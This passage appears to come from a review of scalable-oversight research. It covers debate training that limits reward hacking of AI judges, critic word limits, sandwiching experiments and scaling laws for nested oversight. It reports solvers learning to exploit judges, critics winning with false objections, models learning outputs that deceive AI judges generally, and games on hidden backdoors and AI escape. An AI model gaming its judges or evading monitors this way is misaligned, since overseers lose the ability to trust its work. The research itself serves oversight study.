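Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising during training while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Only the solutions it was reading had changed, since the judge could not get tired, as a person writing such assessments might.

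With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and by the paper's own account, its statistics overstate the certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

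The researchers think it matters more that the peak in accuracy lasts than how high it is. A developer who knows the answers can stop training when accuracy starts to fall, but one who doesn't sees only the reward, which keeps rising after the peak, as approval did in the selection example. However, the comparison slightly favours debate. The team trained the debating model at a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may explain some of the extra stability.

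Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, much as human raters usually do, and the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Zhu and colleagues had similarly found that numbered steps did not make justifications easier to check. In preliminary trials, a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic.

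### Limiting what the critic can write

The result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. The team told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised it for going over. In earlier trials without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A judge that rejects nearly everything gives correct and wrong solutions almost the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

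The critic had two advantages. The judge was biased towards longer arguments. The critic also wrote second, so it could tailor its objection to the solution, while the solver had to write something that would withstand any objection.

The word limit works like a constraint on an interface. It reduces how much persuasive text the judge has to read and forces the critic to choose its best point, without making the judge more capable or the critic more honest. There are signs that such a limit would also protect people. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to match the length of their messages and the speed at which they wrote.

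Instructions to the critic had no such effect. In some runs the team told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and in others to make the strongest case it could against the solution. After training, critics with either instruction behaved the same way and rarely conceded that a solution was right, because the reward had outweighed the instruction.

The researchers acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to see it. Accuracy on these problems was similar under all three limits, but a flaw in a long contract or program could take much more explaining than a mistake in a calculation.

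A critic that can tell correct solutions from wrong ones may still struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the team trained the critic using the true answers and kept the solver fixed. The critic learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

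The team also let the solver reply to the critic, which made no difference with the ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its assessments under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge with a critic. An overseer who cannot work out the answer is in a similar position to the weakened judge, so the rebuttal result with that judge may be the more relevant one.

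It did not come from an honest exchange, though, because many of the critic's objections to the weakened judge were false. The Google DeepMind team accepts false objections in principle if the solver's answers improve, because after training it would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. But the same critic would be a poor assistant for a human rater who needs to know which objections to believe.

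### Better answers from a worse judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its experiment with a similar one that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran at about the same time. The solver's accuracy also rose in the Wells experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

These results are compatible, because a solver can learn from a very poor judge. Suppose spurious objections lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they are still twice as likely to be rewarded as wrong ones, so training still favours them. But the two acceptance rates could converge as the critic improves, removing that advantage, and a developer without the true answers would not see this happening.

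The Google DeepMind team points to one difference between the experiments. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, and they restricted its private reasoning, which the team thinks was meant to leave room for improvement. This may also have affected the critic, because when most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to point out and can win mainly by inventing some. If so, the problem could return in any successful training run, because the solver makes fewer mistakes as it improves.

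Models also need some ability before this kind of training can work. Guan and Hou used much smaller models with the prover-estimator protocol and got no improvement.

### What makes a judge easier to fool

Some judges gain nothing from a critic even before training begins. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming tasks and logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing from the solver alone, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judges mainly got better at recognising wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

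In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and its presence made the judge check less. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by one of these judges and found that it had verified the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Skitka's flight students had likewise checked their instruments less when a computer seemed to be checking them.

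Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique produced almost all the benefit and that further rounds changed few verdicts. This appears to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which a rebuttal helped the weakened judge. But Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts, and a rebuttal may matter more once a critic has learned to exploit the judge.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics without a critic, using 12 pairings of model and frozen judge. The judge accepted more answers by the end of training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

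To measure how far a judge had deteriorated, Wang used

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where f₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and f is the share it accepts later. If the judge accepted 20% at first and now accepts 60%, h is 0.5, so half of the errors it would once have caught now get through. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start tended to deteriorate less (a correlation of −0.69). Size was a poor guide across model families. Three judges with seven or eight billion parameters, each paired with the smaller model, reached 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

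Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance went against the common expectation that the gap in ability between judge and model determines how soon hacking begins. In one, hacking began 3.5 times sooner for the judge with the larger lead over its model. If a judge's own skill mattered more than its lead, developers could protect the judge by improving it, even while the models pulled ahead. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of skill from that of lead. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve about as many problems as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the model is far ahead.

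Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a defence that needs no critic, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one it is judging. Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to similar problems. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the answer, and 1.2% when made to commit to its own answer first.

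Buçinca and colleagues had tested the same idea on people, with much weaker results. The AI judge did better because it accepted only answers that matched its own, so it could approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge had an error rate of about 7%, because Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning only when it produced answers, not when it judged them. If a judge gets 90% of the problems wrong, this limit guarantees almost nothing, and the judge would also reject most correct answers.

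Letting the judge reason at length is another possible defence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models easily exploited judges that did not reason. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with a separate, stronger judge, but they did so by learning to write outputs that deceive AI judges in general. The Google DeepMind team suggests using a stronger AI judge in place of the truth when testing debate on tasks without known answers. This finding complicates that proposal, because a high score from the stronger judge could mean either that the answers are better or that they are better at deceiving AI judges.

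### If the judge were a person

Every judge in these training experiments is an AI, partly because there is so much to judge. The Google DeepMind judge voted eight times on every attempt, and a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. The team expects people to write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging each attempt. Auditors would still have to read some of the same arguments, and they might respond to them differently than an AI judge would.

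Fatigue would probably make a human judge less reliable. A trained critic that rarely concedes objects to almost every solution, so when most solutions are correct, most of its objections are false alarms. A person who has read hundreds of these objections may stop taking them seriously. Shorter critiques would take less effort to read, so a word limit might help people more than it helped the AI judge.

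People also learn, whereas the same argument will mislead a frozen judge every time. In the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, participants became harder to mislead as the experiment went on. Developers can also update an AI judge during training, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the model and its judge may settle into a better-hidden form of reward hacking. If people's verdicts were used to train a reward model, what people learned would affect the model in training only after a delay, because the reward model stays fixed until developers collect new verdicts.

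Deference could help or hurt a judge's reliability. Some AI judges defer too, like the one that summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. In the study by Carro and colleagues, an opponent helped most people who started with the right answer keep it. If that effect lasted through training, a critic might protect human judges better than AI ones. But a critic trained on people's verdicts would learn which objections they find convincing, and in the detective debates a persuasive style swayed people even without that training.

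## Can today's experiments stand in for oversight of superhuman models?

In the training experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see when a judge was wrong. An experiment on overseeing a superhuman model would need answers to questions that its overseers can't answer. In mathematics, software can supply some of these answers by checking proofs that no person could have written. For most other questions, researchers have to recreate part of the overseer's position with today's people and models.

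### Questions that experts can check

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching in 2021. It uses a model that is more capable than its overseers but less capable than a group of experts. The overseers try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then judge whether they succeeded. Researchers revise the overseers' technique and repeat the experiment until the overseers succeed on the first attempt, without correction from experts.

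Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. They used answer keys in place of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not train it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many at university or professional level. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story. Each group answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

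| Accuracy | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result without people | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result, but the experiment was very small. Each group had five members, and the researchers excluded one from each because those two scored too high alone (84% and 89%) to count as less capable than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they never had to decide when their method was reliable. Their confidence was unreliable too, since the exam group's combined vote was right only 81% of the time when it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

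Recchia and colleagues later analysed the conversations. On exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If skilful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations should have ended in right answers more often. People probably also asked more about harder questions, so questioning may still have helped. But the pattern fits a simpler strategy, in which people answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else.

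A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. If people know a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of the rest, together they score

k + (1 − k)m

With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If, instead of guessing, they accept the answers of a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they will score 75.6%, almost exactly what the participants scored with the model. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't.

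The gain over the model alone is k(1 − m). That is 18 points in this example, but 2 points if the model is right 95% of the time and 0.4 points if it is right 99% of the time. The gain shrinks as models learn more, even though people know as much as before. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, which covered topics unfamiliar to most people, participants did worse than they would have by copying the model's answers.

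The story results are more convincing. Conversation length was unrelated to accuracy there, and the same calculation predicts only 72% accuracy, below the 76.8% participants reached. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and then find it in the story, so some of their gain may have come from actually checking the model's claims.

Researchers still use sandwiching. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without the expertise to check software direct a model that writes it, and experts evaluate the result. But sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and any error they miss is counted as correct. Once models overtake the experts in a subject, researchers have to move to another subject where models are still weak and oversight is easier.

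### Hiding the evidence from the judge

Khan and colleagues distinguish debates in which the debaters are more capable than the judge from those in which they only have more information. Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, which *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* calls artificial because a superhuman model would probably also be better than people at mathematics, logic and creative work.

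In the same paper, every AI judge, even the weakest, did better with the hidden article than with a debate. An information gap closes once the judge has the document, but a superhuman model's full reasoning might not help a person, who may be unable to follow it.

Elasky and colleagues add that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better. Help finding evidence is still useful to an overseer who could understand it but has no time to read a thousand documents, though it is less useful to someone who has the whole proof and can't tell which step is wrong.

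Carro and colleagues avoided hidden texts by choosing subjects that most people know little about and debaters that outscore the AI judges on general benchmarks. For the human judges, though, the gap was still mostly in factual knowledge. They could have found out with a short web search whether supersonic airliners had existed. The researchers acknowledge that the questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, not because they required long reasoning. They also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

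### AI models in place of people

Weaker AI models are much cheaper judges than people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. If a developer plans to use AI judges, an experiment with them tests the actual overseer. Problems arise when researchers use AI judges to predict how people would do.

The best AI judges agree closely with people on routine grading. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges and placed 27 in its top tier for agreement with human graders, who agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.80. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agreed with people about debate speeches at least as well as people agreed with each other, although strong models tended to give lower scores. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that agreement with people varied greatly across datasets, so researchers need to check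 it for each new task, as Zhu and colleagues did by comparing their AI raters with students.

An AI judge can agree with people on most answers and still differ from them on the cases that matter most for oversight. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are persuasive errors, which people accept and the AI judge rejects, and that they agree on the other 90. Their agreement is 90%, but the AI judge's verdicts don't show that people are being misled. An AI judge can predict how people would do only if it makes the same mistakes.

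Existing AI judges are often poor substitutes for human judges. The debates that helped people in Carro and colleagues' study did not help most of the AI judges. In the Covid-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with personas modelled on the participants were poor substitutes because they were more accurate than the participants. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* warns that AI judges may be especially poor substitutes on subjective questions, where a judge's prior beliefs have more influence.

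Treating a person as a very weak model and extrapolating from the trend among AI judges may also give the wrong prediction. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, when nothing was hidden from the judges, the weakest judge did worse with a debate than alone, a stronger one did better, and a judge as capable as the debaters again did worse. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern among their AI judges and tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Yet their human judges, who presumably faced the largest gap, benefited from debate. The researchers note that people and models differ in more than capability. One possible difference is that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly.

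### People in place of the AI

Experiments can instead have people play the AI, as Irving and Askell proposed in 2019. The main advantage of using people was that they lied more convincingly than GPT-4 did in 2023, but AI has since become more persuasive than expert human debaters.

Human debaters remain useful for finding weaknesses in a debate protocol. In OpenAI's early trials, they showed that ambiguous language could win a debate, and a protocol that people can exploit will probably not withstand a more capable model. Withstanding human debaters is a much weaker test than withstanding such a model, because human debaters know no more than human experts and can't practise against the same judge thousands of times, as a model in training can.

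### Measuring how oversight changes with the gap

If no experiment can include a superhuman model, researchers can measure how success changes across the models they have and project the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games. In each one, an AI overseer tries to stop or catch an AI opponent, or to judge correctly between two of them. Many models played both roles, and the researchers turned the win rates into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

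1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the overseer's score in the game and H is the opponent's. Equal scores give 50%, and an opponent with a 400-point lead leaves the overseer a 9% chance.

The researchers then related these scores to each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a model's score in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise with ability, and flatten again once the model played as well as possible. Scores in a simple counting game went through all three stages.

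| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them | Helps the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters argue | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Helps the opponent more | 10.0% |
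| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps the overseer but not the opponent | 9.4% |

The percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer beats an equally able opponent 10 times out of 11, and each point of a model's general ability adds one point to its score in the game, whichever side it plays. A single step to a model 400 points stronger succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, while four steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each but only 52% together. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. The estimated success rates generally fell as the gap in ability widened.

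Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random would be right half the time. A random player would almost never win the other games, so Debate's much higher figure doesn't show that it is the safest.

The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested without flattening. They also assume that the steps are independent, although a deceptive model that passed one check could let the next model through. Finally, they count a won game as a successful step, even though catching one backdoor doesn't make the model that wrote it a trustworthy overseer.

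The games are also simpler than real oversight. The opponents were instructed to deceive rather than trained to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. More capable models were no better at hiding a working backdoor and scored higher only because more of their backdoors worked. Chatbot Arena scores may partly reflect how pleasant people find a model's answers. The debate questions did not get harder as the models improved, and Recchia and colleagues point out that stronger judges may therefore simply have known more of the answers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and recommend repeating the work in more realistic settings, including RLHF.

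### What a more telling experiment would include

Experiments could be improved by comparing each oversight method with simply deferring to a model that chooses its own answer. Consultancy in which the model must argue for an assigned answer is too easy to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

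Researchers should also report separate results for when the model is right and when it is wrong. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for example, the AI chose the right answer to questions about hidden articles 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall when it argued alone than when it faced an opponent. But when it chose the wrong answer, judges were much more accurate with an opponent. A developer who saw only the overall score would choose to have the AI argue alone, and judges would then miss more of its mistakes.

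The model should also have been trained against the raters. In the experiments by Engels and colleagues and in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the models were only instructed to persuade or deceive, and the second paper notes that earlier honesty training may have made its models worse at arguing for wrong answers. Roger, who proposed open consultancy in 2024, wanted the consultant to be trained on the evaluator's verdicts. Later studies left out this training, and Recchia and colleagues observe that open consultancy has been hard to outperform even without it. Training directly on people's verdicts would be expensive, but researchers could train a model against a reward model fitted to those verdicts, then have new raters judge its answers from before and after training. The disputed RLHF experiment on misleading people did roughly this, but its model could see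 only a fraction of each story.

Finally, the experiment should cover capability gaps of several sizes. Elasky and colleagues used five pairs of models, in which the debater's solve rate was between 9 and 50 percentage points higher than the judge's alone. But the small gaps were all on programming tasks and the large ones all on logic puzzles, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gap from that of the task. A better design would keep the same kind of task and the same raters while the models became more capable and the questions harder. If raters caught 60% of the weakest model's errors, 45% of the next model's and 30% of the strongest model's, a developer would have some warning before relying on them to check a more capable one. A steady 60% would be more encouraging, but the next model might still make kinds of errors that none of the raters had seen.
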